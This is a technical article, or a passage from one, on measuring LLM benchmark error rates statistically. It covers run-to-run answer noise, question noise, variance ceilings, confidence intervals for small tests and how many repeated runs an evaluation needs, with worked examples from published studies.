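| Model | At least 51 right | At least 90 right | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 64% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 67% | 70% |

The two models' scores differ by eight points at the lowest threshold and are nearly equal at the highest. The highest threshold is so strict that even a question that a model answers correctly with probability 0.99 passes only 37% of the time.

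Meincke and colleagues conclude that neither model did significantly better than random guessing when all 100 answers to a question had to be right. But they compared these scores with 25%, the accuracy of a single guess. That baseline fits only a program that picks one letter at random for each question and repeats it 100 times. A program that guessed afresh each time would almost never get even 51 of 100 answers right on a four-option question, so both models were far more reliable than repeated guessing.

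The effect of the prompt's format also depended on the threshold. Without the standard prompt's instruction on how to phrase the answer, the error rate under the 100-of-100 rule was 8.6 points higher for GPT-4o and 12.1 points higher for GPT-4o mini. With a threshold of 51, the difference was only 1.5 points, and for GPT-4o mini the error rate was lower without the instruction. One possible reason is that a single unparsed reply is enough to fail a question under the 100-of-100 rule but rarely changes the result with a threshold of 51.

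### Why large differences on single questions cancel out

Meincke and colleagues also compared a polite wording ("Please answer the following question") with a commanding one ("I order you to answer the following question"). GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with the polite wording on one question, and 63 points more often with the commanding wording on another. Over the whole test, its scores with the two wordings differed by 0 to 4 points, depending on the threshold, and none of the differences was significant.

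Chance can't explain the differences above 60 percentage points. With 100 independent answers per wording, the difference on one question has a standard error of at most √(2 × 0.25/100), or about 7 points. Among 198 questions, chance alone would typically produce a largest difference of around 20 points in each direction. The smallest differences in the published list, at 22 points, may be due in large part to chance. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, which might not be true at temperature zero if the server handled all requests with one wording under similar conditions. Part of a difference could then come from the server instead of the wording.

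Readers can check this cancelling in the published list of the ten questions that gained most from the polite wording and the ten that gained most from the commanding wording. The gains add up to 3.15 questions for the polite wording and 3.99 for the commanding wording. The net effect is 0.84 of a question in favour of the commanding wording, or 0.4 percentage points on a 198-question test.

When a change in wording helps on some questions and hurts on others more or less at random, its effects partly cancel in the average. If the effects are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15 points, their average over 198 questions has a standard deviation of 15/√198, or about 1.1 points. The near-zero averages in the persona studies could therefore hide large effects on individual questions. The wording may then matter a lot to someone with one particular question, but to benefit,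 that person would have to know in advance which wording suits it.

The difference remained in one case, where GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher with the polite wording under the threshold of 51 (p = 0.006). This was one of 36 comparisons between prompts, and the researchers did not correct for multiple testing. A threshold can also magnify small changes. If a wording raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.48 to 0.54, the question's mean score rises by only six points, but under the 51-of-100 rule the question will usually go from wrong to right.

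### Stable scores from unstable answers

Repeated runs can have almost identical error rates even when many individual answers change. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) measures this with a consistency rate, which is the share of all possible pairs of answers to a question that match, averaged over the questions. Like the total agreement rate, it ignores the answer key, but its expected value doesn't fall as the evaluator adds runs. A switch from one wrong option to another lowers the consistency rate without changing the error rate.

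*SCORE* tests a model in three ways: with ten wordings of the prompt, with the options in different orders, and with five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7. In the seed test on MMLU-Pro, the accuracy of Llama-3.1 405B stayed between 72.6% and 72.9%, but only 83.3% of answer pairs matched. For Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 44.1% to 46.2%, and 54.4% of pairs matched.

The scores are stable because the test is long. If two runs of the larger model disagree on 16.7% of 12,032 questions, and every disagreement turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.167/12,032), or 0.4 points. Switches between wrong options make that standard deviation smaller. This model's accuracy varied more when the wording changed, from 69.5% to 73.9%, because shifts that move many questions in the same direction don't cancel out.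 The consistency rate was only slightly lower, at 79.8%.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, used a stricter definition, under which a model answers a question consistently if it picks the same option at least nine times out of ten. They tested 12 open models on MMLU-Redux and 14 on MedQA, a set of 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. The paper counts these as 26 models, although eight took both tests. Here are four of the results on MMLU-Redux:

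| Model | Temperature | Error rate | Questions answered consistently | Error rate on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 35.5% | 79% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 38.4% | 50% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 19.5% | 98% | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 19.5% | 94% | 17% |

Small models typically answered 50% to 85% of questions consistently at the best temperature, and the three medium-sized models at least 96%. Yet for nearly all models on MMLU-Redux, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was below one point. The exception was Mixtral 8x7B, at 9 to 11 points, even though it answered 98% or 99% of questions consistently. One faulty run could explain both figures, because the nine-out-of-ten rule still counts a question as consistent when one answer differs. The table also shows identical results in every column for two Granite models of different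 sizes, which looks like a copying error.

A consistent answer is more likely to be right on MMLU-Redux, especially if it stays consistent at a high temperature, but this depends on the model and the test. On MedQA at a temperature of 0.3, the medical model BioMistral-7B answered 75% of questions consistently, but only 34% of those answers were right.

Some systems use agreement between runs to decide whether to answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of models that carry out tasks in several steps, a majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but the models then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. This accuracy can't be compared with accuracy on the whole test, because the skipped questions tend to be harder.

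A medical study found a weaker link between consistency and accuracy. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave three models 518 licensing exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease. They used five prompts and ran each combination of model, prompt and question or case 100 times at a temperature of 0.5, for 912,000 replies in total. The models wrote a diagnosis without seeing any options, so the researchers used a program to measure how similar the replies were in meaning. They also measured how widely each model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens.

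For GPT-4 on the exam questions, neither measure differed significantly between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases under four of the five prompts. Under the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, the model's token probabilities were more concentrated in correctly diagnosed cases. This is weak evidence about multiple-choice tests. The judgments of correctness came from an earlier study, so Shyr and colleagues could not tell how many of the 100 new replies to each question were right. Two replies can also be very similar in wording and meaning but name different diseases.

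### A Bayesian average

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian score, which combines the observed answers with an assumption made before testing about the model's probability of answering each question correctly. If every probability between 0 and 1 is assumed to be equally likely, a question with *c* right answers out of *n* gets an estimated success probability of (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten right answers out of ten therefore give 11/12, or 91.7%, instead of 100%. The method also gives an uncertainty interval for the test score, even when all the answers to a question agree, and can score partly correct answers.

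This score ranks models in the same order as the plain mean if every model gives the same number of answers. But its estimate of the error rate can be quite different, because the formula pulls every question towards 50%. A model with a measured error rate of 10% over ten runs gets (10 × 0.10 + 1)/12, or 16.7%. With the same measured rate after a single run, it would get 36.7%. On tests where models are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the plain mean is a better estimate of the error rate unless the evaluator uses a more realistic prior.

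Hariri and colleagues compared their Bayesian score with pass@k on four mathematics contests, using 11 models and 80 answers per question. On one contest, the ranking of the models settled after an average of 44 answers per question with the Bayesian score and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On another, the averages were 27 and 49. The plain mean gives the same rankings as the Bayesian score, so it settles just as quickly. But the researchers treated the ranking by mean accuracy after 80 answers as the correct one. Pass@k measures something else and may rank the models differently even with unlimited answers, so part of its disadvantage comes from being compared with that ranking.

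## Separating variation between answers from variation between questions

Luck affects a mean error rate in two ways. The model may happen to give better or worse answers than usual, and the test may happen to contain easier or harder questions. Repeating the test reduces the first effect but not the second. An evaluator who separates the two can work out how precise a score is and how much more precise additional runs could make it.

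### The variance of a mean score

Miller applied the standard statistical treatment of this problem to language model tests in 2024. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) express the problem as a hierarchical model with two random steps. The first draws a question, with success probability *p_i*, from a large population. These probabilities have mean μ and variance σ_b², the question noise. The second draws the language model's answers to that question, each of which is right with probability *p_i*.

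A single answer scores 1 with probability *p_i* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p_i*(1 − *p_i*). The average of R independent answers to the same question has a variance of *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)/R. Over all questions in the population, this averages μ_w/R, where μ_w is the answer noise. The law of total variance then adds the variance of the *p_i* themselves, so a question's average score has a variance of σ_b² + μ_w/R. The mean of N independently drawn questions has one Nth of that:

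Variance of the score (population) = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N

If the evaluator cares only about the questions in the test, their success probabilities are fixed and only the answers vary:

Variance of the score (fixed test) = μ_w/(NR)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. The error rate and the accuracy have the same standard error because they add up to 1.

The two noises always add up to μ(1 − μ). With an accuracy of 0.70, for example, they add up to 0.21, which could consist of an answer noise of 0.06 and a question noise of 0.15. A test with 200 questions then has these standard errors, in percentage points:

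| Runs | Population standard error | Fixed-test standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.7 | 0 |

If the measured error rate is 30%, going from one run to ten narrows the 95% interval for the population error rate only slightly, from 23.6%–36.4% to 24.5%–35.5%. It narrows the interval for the fixed-test error rate much more, from 26.6%–33.4% to 28.9%–31.1%. Even unlimited runs on these 200 questions would estimate the population error rate only as precisely as a single run on 280 questions.

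### Estimating the two noises

To estimate the noises, the evaluator needs at least two runs and the result of every question in each. Let p̂_i be the share of the R answers to question *i* that are right. The answer noise is then estimated by

μ̂_w = (1/N) Σ_i [R/(R − 1)] p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)

The factor R/(R − 1) is needed because p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) is too low on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, so that *p_i*(1 − *p_i*) is 0.25. In two runs, its results match half the time, which gives p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) = 0, and differ half the time, which gives 0.25. The average is 0.125, and multiplying by the factor, which is 2 for two runs, gives the correct 0.25. With two runs, the formula equals the estimate used earlier for Kassis's repeated runs, half the share of questions whose result changed.

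The question noise is estimated by

σ̂_b² = s² − μ̂_w/R

where s² is the sample variance of the p̂_i, that is, the sum of their squared distances from their mean, divided by N − 1. The subtraction is necessary because the p̂_i differ partly by luck, even between questions of equal difficulty. If the true question noise is close to zero, the estimate can come out negative.

In three runs of the five-question test from the beginning, the model got the questions right 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0 times. Only the third and fourth questions had mixed results. Each contributes (3/2)(1/3)(2/3) = 1/3, so the estimated answer noise is (2/3)/5, or 0.133. The five shares of correct answers have a sample variance of 0.200, which leaves 0.200 − 0.133/3 = 0.156 for the question noise. The true success probabilities give 0.108 for answer noise and 0.173 for question noise, so the estimates are fairly close for such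 a small test.

Leaving out the correction can cause large errors that adding questions doesn't remove, because every question has the same bias. Wang checked this on the mathematics test MATH500, using five answers per question to estimate the question noise in the difference between two models. Without the correction, the estimates were off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

An evaluator who wants only the population standard error doesn't need to separate variation between answers from variation between questions. The formula √(s²/N) gives that standard error for any number of runs, including one. But the evaluator can't estimate the fixed-test standard error from a single run, because one run doesn't show which answers would have changed on another run.

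### Why a few run totals are a poor guide

A more obvious way to measure answer noise is to run the test a few times and take the standard deviation of the scores. This is correct on average but very imprecise. Wang simulated 100 questions, each answered five times with a 50% chance of being right each time, and estimated the variance of the score both from the five run totals and from the question-level results. Over 10,000 simulations, the estimates from the totals had about 500 times the variance of those from the question-level results.

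The true standard error of one run in this simulation is 5 points. An estimate from five totals will typically fall between 1.7 and 8.3 points, because five numbers give little information about their spread. The question-level formula uses the disagreements among the answers to each of the 100 questions, and its estimate will typically fall between 4.8 and 5.2 points.

The advantage is smaller when most questions are easy or hard for the model. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on two-thirds of a 200-question test and always gives the same result on the rest, I calculate a factor of about 44 instead of 500. That is still a strong reason to keep the question-level results.

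*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives the standard deviation of three runs for each test. This averages 0.2 points or less on large tests such as ArabicMMLU, and the most variable results tend to come from small tests, such as two with 100 and 180 questions. The formula predicts this pattern. With an answer noise of 0.06, one run has a fixed-test standard error of 0.24 points on 10,000 questions and 2.4 points on 100. But the standard deviation between runs doesn't measure question noise, so even if it is low, the model might score differently on other questions.

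### What a second answer to the same question is worth

Repeated answers to one question tend to agree, so they contain less information about the population error rate than answers to different questions. The intraclass correlation measures this:

ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w)

The correlation between two answers to the same question, ρ, is 1 if the model always gets the same result on a given question and 0 if all questions are equally difficult for it. R answers to one question give as much information about the error rate as R/(1 + (R − 1)ρ) answers to different questions. In the 200-question example, ρ is 0.15/0.21, or 0.71, so ten answers to one question are equivalent to 1.35 answers to different questions.

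However many runs the evaluator does, this number can't exceed 1/ρ, which equals 1 + μ_w/σ_b². *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit the variance ceiling. It is the largest factor by which repeated runs can reduce the score's variance, compared with a single run, when the score is used to estimate performance on the whole population. In the example the ceiling is 1.4, so unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by 1 − 1/√1.4, or 15%.

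Models that grade other models' answers show the same effect. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from several models and found intraclass correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the intraclass correlation and the answer noise alongside the accuracy. This makes sense, but the correlation is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model's consistency. Adding very easy and very hard questions raises the correlation even if the model's behaviour on the other questions stays the same.

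For ten runs on 200 questions, the correct standard error is 2.8 points for the population error rate and 0.5 points for the fixed-test error rate. A common mistake is to pool all 2,000 answers as if each came from a different question. This gives a standard error of √(0.21/2,000), or 1.0 point, which is much too small for the population error rate and about twice the correct value for the fixed-test error rate.

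### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities on recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website that checks submitted programs with hidden tests. They gave 99 problems to 16 models, with two versions of the prompt and five runs each, which produced 15,840 graded programs. They requested a temperature of 0.3, which one of the models doesn't accept. The system message always assigned the persona of an expert Python programmer, so the study can't show how the persona affected the noise.

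The table shows results for six of the models, using the more detailed prompt. The last three columns give the full width of the 95% interval in percentage points.

| Model | Error rate | Answer noise | Question noise | Variance ceiling | Pooled | Population | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.8% | 0.064 | 0.090 | 1.71 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.0% | 0.048 | 0.088 | 1.54 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
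| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.9% | 0.087 | 0.163 | 1.53 | 8.7 | 17.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.4% | 0.055 | 0.188 | 1.29 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 0.042 | 0.209 | 1.20 | 8.8 | 18.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 65.3% | 0.011 | 0.218 | 1.05 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

The researchers left out two models whose settings were inconsistent. Across the other 14, the pooled interval was a median of 2.05 times too narrow for the population error rate and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed-test error rate. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true population error rate only 60% to 72% of the time.

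The median variance ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the median model's population interval by 14%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ceiling, and its interval would still narrow by only 23%. Repetition helped so little because the models were very consistent. On average, a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five on 80% of problems.

The researchers ranked the 16 models and checked the ranking with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of problems from the original ones, with replacement, and recalculates the scores. At the 95% level, they could not distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. These include the pairs among the top three models, whose accuracies were 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%.

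The ranking is less uncertain if only these 99 problems matter. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 69.1% and Qwen-Plus 63.6%, and the two were not separated in the bootstrap. But with the problems held fixed, their answer noises of 0.065 and 0.057 imply a standard error of 1.6 points for the 5.5-point difference. Gemini is therefore almost certainly better on these problems, but its lead on other LeetCode problems remains uncertain.

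The ceilings are estimates, and the 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from 1.41 to 2.28. A trial with two runs on all 99 problems typically gave an interval 0.54 wide, compared with 0.33 for five runs. Two runs are enough to tell whether repetition is nearly useless or quite valuable, but not to plan precisely. The study also uses the two kinds of noise to calculate the most efficient combination of problems and runs.

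### Multiple-choice tests can have a higher ceiling

The median of 1.34 may not apply to multiple-choice tests, because guesses succeed more often there. A model that can't solve a coding problem almost never passes the hidden tests by luck, so the problem adds almost no answer noise. A model that guesses at random among four options on each run is right a quarter of the time, which adds 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, to the answer noise. If it guessed on every question, there would be no question noise, and more runs would keep reducing the total noise. Real models often repeat the same wrong option, which reduces answer noise, so the net effect needs to be measured.

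Zhang and colleagues had four open models answer each question 50 times at a temperature of 0.7, with written reasoning. Two of their tests, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, are multiple-choice. MuSR has 756 questions about long stories. The paper does not list the variation between answers or between questions, but its accuracies and standard errors are enough to estimate both.

| Test | Model | Error rate | Answer noise | Question noise | Variance ceiling |
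|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-70B | 36.6% | 0.039 | 0.193 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 0.066 | 0.183 | 1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0% | 0.095 | 0.154 | 1.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ministral-8B | 63.7% | 0.134 | 0.097 | 2.4 |
| MuSR | Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 0.100 | 0.144 | 1.7 |
| MuSR | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 0.136 | 0.070 | 2.9 |
| MuSR | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.1% | 0.185 | 0.065 | 3.8 |
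| MuSR | Ministral-8B | 49.2% | 0.195 | 0.055 | 4.6 |

The two Llama models have about the same ceilings on MMLU-Pro as the models in the coding study, but for Ministral-8B on MuSR, unlimited runs would cut the population standard error by more than half. The higher ceilings could be due to guessing, but also to the temperature, which was higher than in the coding study. The larger Llama has a lower ceiling than the smaller one on both tests, but strength alone doesn't determine the ceiling, since DeepSeek-R1 had a much higher one than the far weaker Qwen-Turbo on the coding problems. An evaluator has to estimate the ceiling for each combination of model, test and temperature.

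The answer noises can also be used to check the runs. If answers to different questions vary independently, the best and worst of 50 runs should typically be 4.5 standard errors apart. On MMLU-Pro, that is a gap of 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 for Ministral-8B, which match the gaps Zhang and colleagues report. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted gap is 1.0 point but the reported gap is 10.0. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the predicted gap is 0.8 and the reported gap is 3.9. Ordinary sampling can't explain the two Llama gaps. Something probably affected whole runs, such as a technical fault or a changed setting.

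Run totals are therefore still useful for detecting problems, although they estimate answer noise poorly. Artificial agreement between runs is harder to detect. If a provider stores a reply and returns it for an identical request, all runs agree and the answer noise appears to be zero. Zhou and colleagues found no systematic differences between their five runs, but note that their checks could not detect stored replies.

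### How temperature divides the noise

At a given accuracy μ, temperature can change how much of the total noise is question noise and how much is answer noise, but their sum stays at μ(1 − μ). Miller illustrates this with a true-or-false test where the success probabilities at T = 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question noise is then 1/12 and the answer noise 1/6. Greedy decoding changes every probability above one half to 1 and every probability below one half to 0. Accuracy stays at 50% and the answer noise disappears, but the question noise triples to 1/4.

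With 200 such questions, a single run has a population standard error of 3.5 points at either temperature. Averaging many runs reduces it to 2.0 points at T = 1 but leaves it at 3.5 with greedy decoding, where all the noise is between questions. Greedy scores vary less from run to run, but they give less information than averaged T = 1 scores about how the model would do on other questions.

Wang observed this shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short computer programs. Question noise was larger than answer noise at a temperature of 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. These measurements concern the difference between two models' scores, so the stable total is an empirical finding and doesn't simply follow from the formula for one model.

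Across many tests, Wang found that answer noise usually exceeded question noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. In the coding study, however, question noise was larger for all 16 models with the more detailed prompt. The two results are compatible because models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the question noise cancels in a paired comparison.

Wang also proposes a model of question difficulty in which the success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters μ and 1 − μ, with many values near 0 and 1 and fewer in between. Under this beta model, answer noise and question noise are equal, so the variance ceiling is 2. That is a reasonable first guess before any repeated runs exist, but the measured ceilings above range from 1.05 to 4.6. Wang reports that the beta model also fails for language models that score close to chance on tests such as MMLU.

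### Related questions and different wordings

The population formula assumes that the test's questions are independent draws. But many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation within groups. On RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test with 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages, the clustered standard error was only 1.1 times the ordinary one. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, it was three times the ordinary one.

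The arithmetic is the same as for repeated answers. With *m* questions per group and a correlation of ρ between questions in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this formula on mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. Given the correlation of 0.74 within templates, the formula predicts that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but it grew by a factor of about 3.5. Accounting for the limited pool of problems removed most of this discrepancy.

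Translations of the same question also form a group. The 888 items in the Igbo culture test described earlier are 296 questions in three language versions. If the correlation between versions were 0.7, the 888 items would give about as much information as 370 independent questions.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the decomposition to prompt wording, temperature and choice of model. Wording adds uncertainty if an evaluator uses one prompt but wants to know the error rate for prompts of that kind in general. Suppose the expected score varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point. After ten runs in the 200-question example, this variation would raise the fixed-test standard error from 0.5 to 1.1 points, but the population standard error only from 2.8 to 3.0. Averaging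 scores over several wordings would reduce this added uncertainty, but more runs or questions with the same wording would not.

### Intervals for small tests

The usual 95% interval assumes a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies only for large tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated results with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and on shorter tests they contained it even less often.

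The interval fails most visibly near 0% and 100%. If a model gets all of 20 questions right, its estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single run. One is the Wilson interval. For a measured error rate *e* on N questions, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*e* + *z*²/(2N) ± *z*√(*e*(1 − *e*)/N + *z*²/(4N²))] / (1 + *z*²/N)

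The other is a Bayesian interval that initially treats every overall accuracy as equally likely. It is the middle 95% of a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of wrong answers plus one and the number of right answers plus one. This method adds only one right and one wrong answer to the whole test, whereas the Bayesian score of Hariri and colleagues pulls the estimate for every question towards 50%.

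| Wrong answers | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 9 of 198 | 1.6% to 7.4% | 2.4% to 8.4% | 2.4% to 8.4% |

The second row is for the top GPQA Diamond score mentioned at the beginning. The normal interval is about as wide as the others, but it lies too low.

Both alternatives assume one answer per question, so entering ten runs of GPQA Diamond as 1,980 answers would repeat the pooling mistake. The evaluator can instead treat each question's answers as a group. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped data and found that only a Bayesian model with a separate success probability for each group gave intervals with the right coverage at every test size. Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap both gave intervals that were too narrow.

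The problem is milder when the test has about 100 questions and the error rate is far from zero. Zhou and colleagues simulated five runs on 99 problems for models with accuracies of about 35%, 64% and 81%. Normal intervals based on the question averages contained the population value 92.7% to 94.9% of the time. Intervals from a bootstrap that redraws both the problems and the runs contained it 94.9% to 95.6% of the time.

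## How many runs an error rate needs

The number of runs needed depends on the precision required, the length of the test and how much the model's answers vary. It also depends on whether the error rate should apply to only the questions tested, to other questions of the same kind, or to other personas too. Published answers range from two runs to several thousand, largely because researchers define "enough" differently.

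### Runs for a chosen precision on a fixed test

On a fixed test of N questions, the error rate after R runs has a standard error of √(μ_w/(NR)), where μ_w is the answer noise. A 95% interval therefore has a half-width of *h* = 1.96√(μ_w/(NR)). Squaring both sides and solving for R gives

R = 1.96²μ_w/(N*h*²)

Here *h* is a fraction, so one percentage point is 0.01. If the answer noise is 0.10, a half-width of one point on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond requires 3.84 × 0.10/(198 × 0.0001) = 19.4 runs, which rounds up to 20. The table shows how many runs the same half-width requires on tests of different lengths.

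| Answer noise | 30 questions | 100 questions | 198 questions | 1,000 questions | 12,032 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 26 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 65 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 129 | 39 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 257 | 77 | 39 | 8 | 1 |

For a given answer noise, the half-width depends only on the total number of answers. With an answer noise of 0.10, a half-width of one point takes about 3,840 answers, which could come from 39 runs of a short test or four runs of a longer one. Halving the half-width takes four times as many answers, so GPQA Diamond would need 78 runs for a half-width of half a point.

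Answer noise can't exceed *e*(1 − *e*) for an error rate *e*, so an evaluator who doesn't know the noise can still work out how many runs are enough. The limit is highest at an error rate of 50%, where it is 0.25, so 49 runs of GPQA Diamond are always enough for a half-width of one point. The top model on Vals AI's leaderboard has an error rate of 4.5%, which lowers the limit to 0.043, and nine runs are enough.

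### What a pilot of two or three runs tells the evaluator

The upper limit is often far too high, since a model may get the same questions wrong every time. Two runs are enough for a better estimate. If D questions change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between them, the estimated answer noise is D/(2N), and the formula becomes

R = 1.96²D/(2N²*h*²)

For GPQA Diamond and a half-width of one point, the number of runs needed is almost exactly D/2. If 24 answers change between two runs, the evaluator needs 12 runs in total, including the two pilot runs.

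The number of changes depends partly on chance. A count of 24 has a standard error of up to 4.6, so the estimated requirement is roughly 10 to 14 runs. A third pilot run lowers the relative error of the answer noise estimate from about 19% to 15%. With three runs, the estimate is a third of the share of questions with mixed results, and about 36 questions would have mixed results in this example. After the planned runs, the evaluator can recalculate the answer noise from all of them and add more runs if the interval is still too wide.

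If a pilot shows no changes, the formula gives zero runs, but the answer noise may still be above zero. When no result changes on 198 questions, the expected share of changes is probably below 3/198, or 1.5%. The answer noise would then be below 0.008, and the two runs already made would be enough for a half-width of one point. This holds only if the provider generated a fresh reply each time instead of returning a stored one.

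Intervals for very consistent models are less reliable because they depend on a few questions with mixed results. Zhou and colleagues simulated five runs on 99 problems and found that 95% fixed-test intervals contained the true value 91.3% to 94.5% of the time. The lowest figure was for their most consistent model.

The same authors tested how well a pilot predicts the variance ceiling, which limits how much repeated runs can improve an estimate of the population error rate. They estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half of their coding problems and compared it with the ceiling on the other half. The estimates were off by an average of 0.25 to 0.27 with two runs and 0.18 to 0.25 with three. Even with all five runs on both halves, the average difference was 0.16, because the halves contained different problems. These errors are large, since the median ceiling was only 0.34 above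 its minimum of 1. A pilot should therefore cover the whole test if possible and use the same temperature as the final measurement.

### More questions or more runs

For the population error rate, the half-width is 1.96√((σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N), where σ_b² is the question noise. More runs shrink only the μ_w/R term. With the earlier example values of 0.15 for question noise and 0.06 for answer noise, a half-width of one point would take about 5,760 questions with unlimited runs or 8,070 with one run.

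The next table shows what an evaluator could achieve with 2,000 answers and the same noises.

| Questions | Runs | Half-width, population error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.6 points |
| 400 | 5 | 3.9 points |
| 200 | 10 | 5.5 points |

If more questions are available at no extra cost, it is therefore best to ask each of 2,000 questions once. Someone with a limited budget for MMLU-Pro, for example, should ask as many different questions as possible before repeating any, except in a small pilot to measure the answer noise.

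New questions are rarely free for the people who write tests. Suppose a question costs *c_p* to write and check, and each answer costs *c_g* to generate and score. A budget B then pays for N = B/(*c_p* + R*c_g*) questions with R answers each. Putting this into the variance formula gives

Variance = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)(*c_p* + R*c_g*)/B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, of which only two depend on R. The term σ_b²*c_g*R grows with more runs, because money spent on repetition can't buy questions. The term μ_w*c_p*/R shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the optimal number of runs:

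R* = √(μ_w*c_p*/(σ_b²*c_g*))

Suppose a question costs $200, an answer costs $0.20, and the noise levels are the same as before. R* is then √(0.4 × 1,000), or 20. With a budget of $20,000, the standard error is 3.95 points with 20 runs, 4.03 with five and 4.58 with one, so most of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions.

This calculation assumes that the test-maker evaluates only one model. If the test-maker evaluates 50 models on the same test, each model's share of the cost of a question is $4, and R* falls to about three. An evaluator who uses an existing test, such as the 198-question GPQA Diamond, cannot add questions. Once the model has answered every question, the evaluator can spend the remaining budget only on more runs.

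In Zhou and colleagues' coding study, answer noise was 0.28 times question noise, so R* was 0.53√(*c_p*/*c_g*). They conclude that repetition is worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, because R* then exceeds 1. But the number of runs must be whole, and two runs beat one only if a problem costs more than 2σ_b²/μ_w times as much as an answer, which is about seven times here. Five runs are optimal when a problem costs 88 times as much as an answer. If the true cost of a problem is ten times higher, using five runs makes the interval only 1.3% wider than the optimal number would, and if it is ten times lower, 9% wider.

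A rough estimate of the costs is therefore enough. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason to do a second or third run is to measure the answer noise, rather than to gain precision.

### Two runs for a stable ranking

To get a stable ranking of models, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They ran each model three times per condition at a temperature of 0.7 and treated the combined result of the three runs as the correct ranking. Of 12 single-run rankings, 10 put at least one pair of models in a different order from the combined ranking. They report that two runs remove about 83% of these inversions and recommend two as a default.

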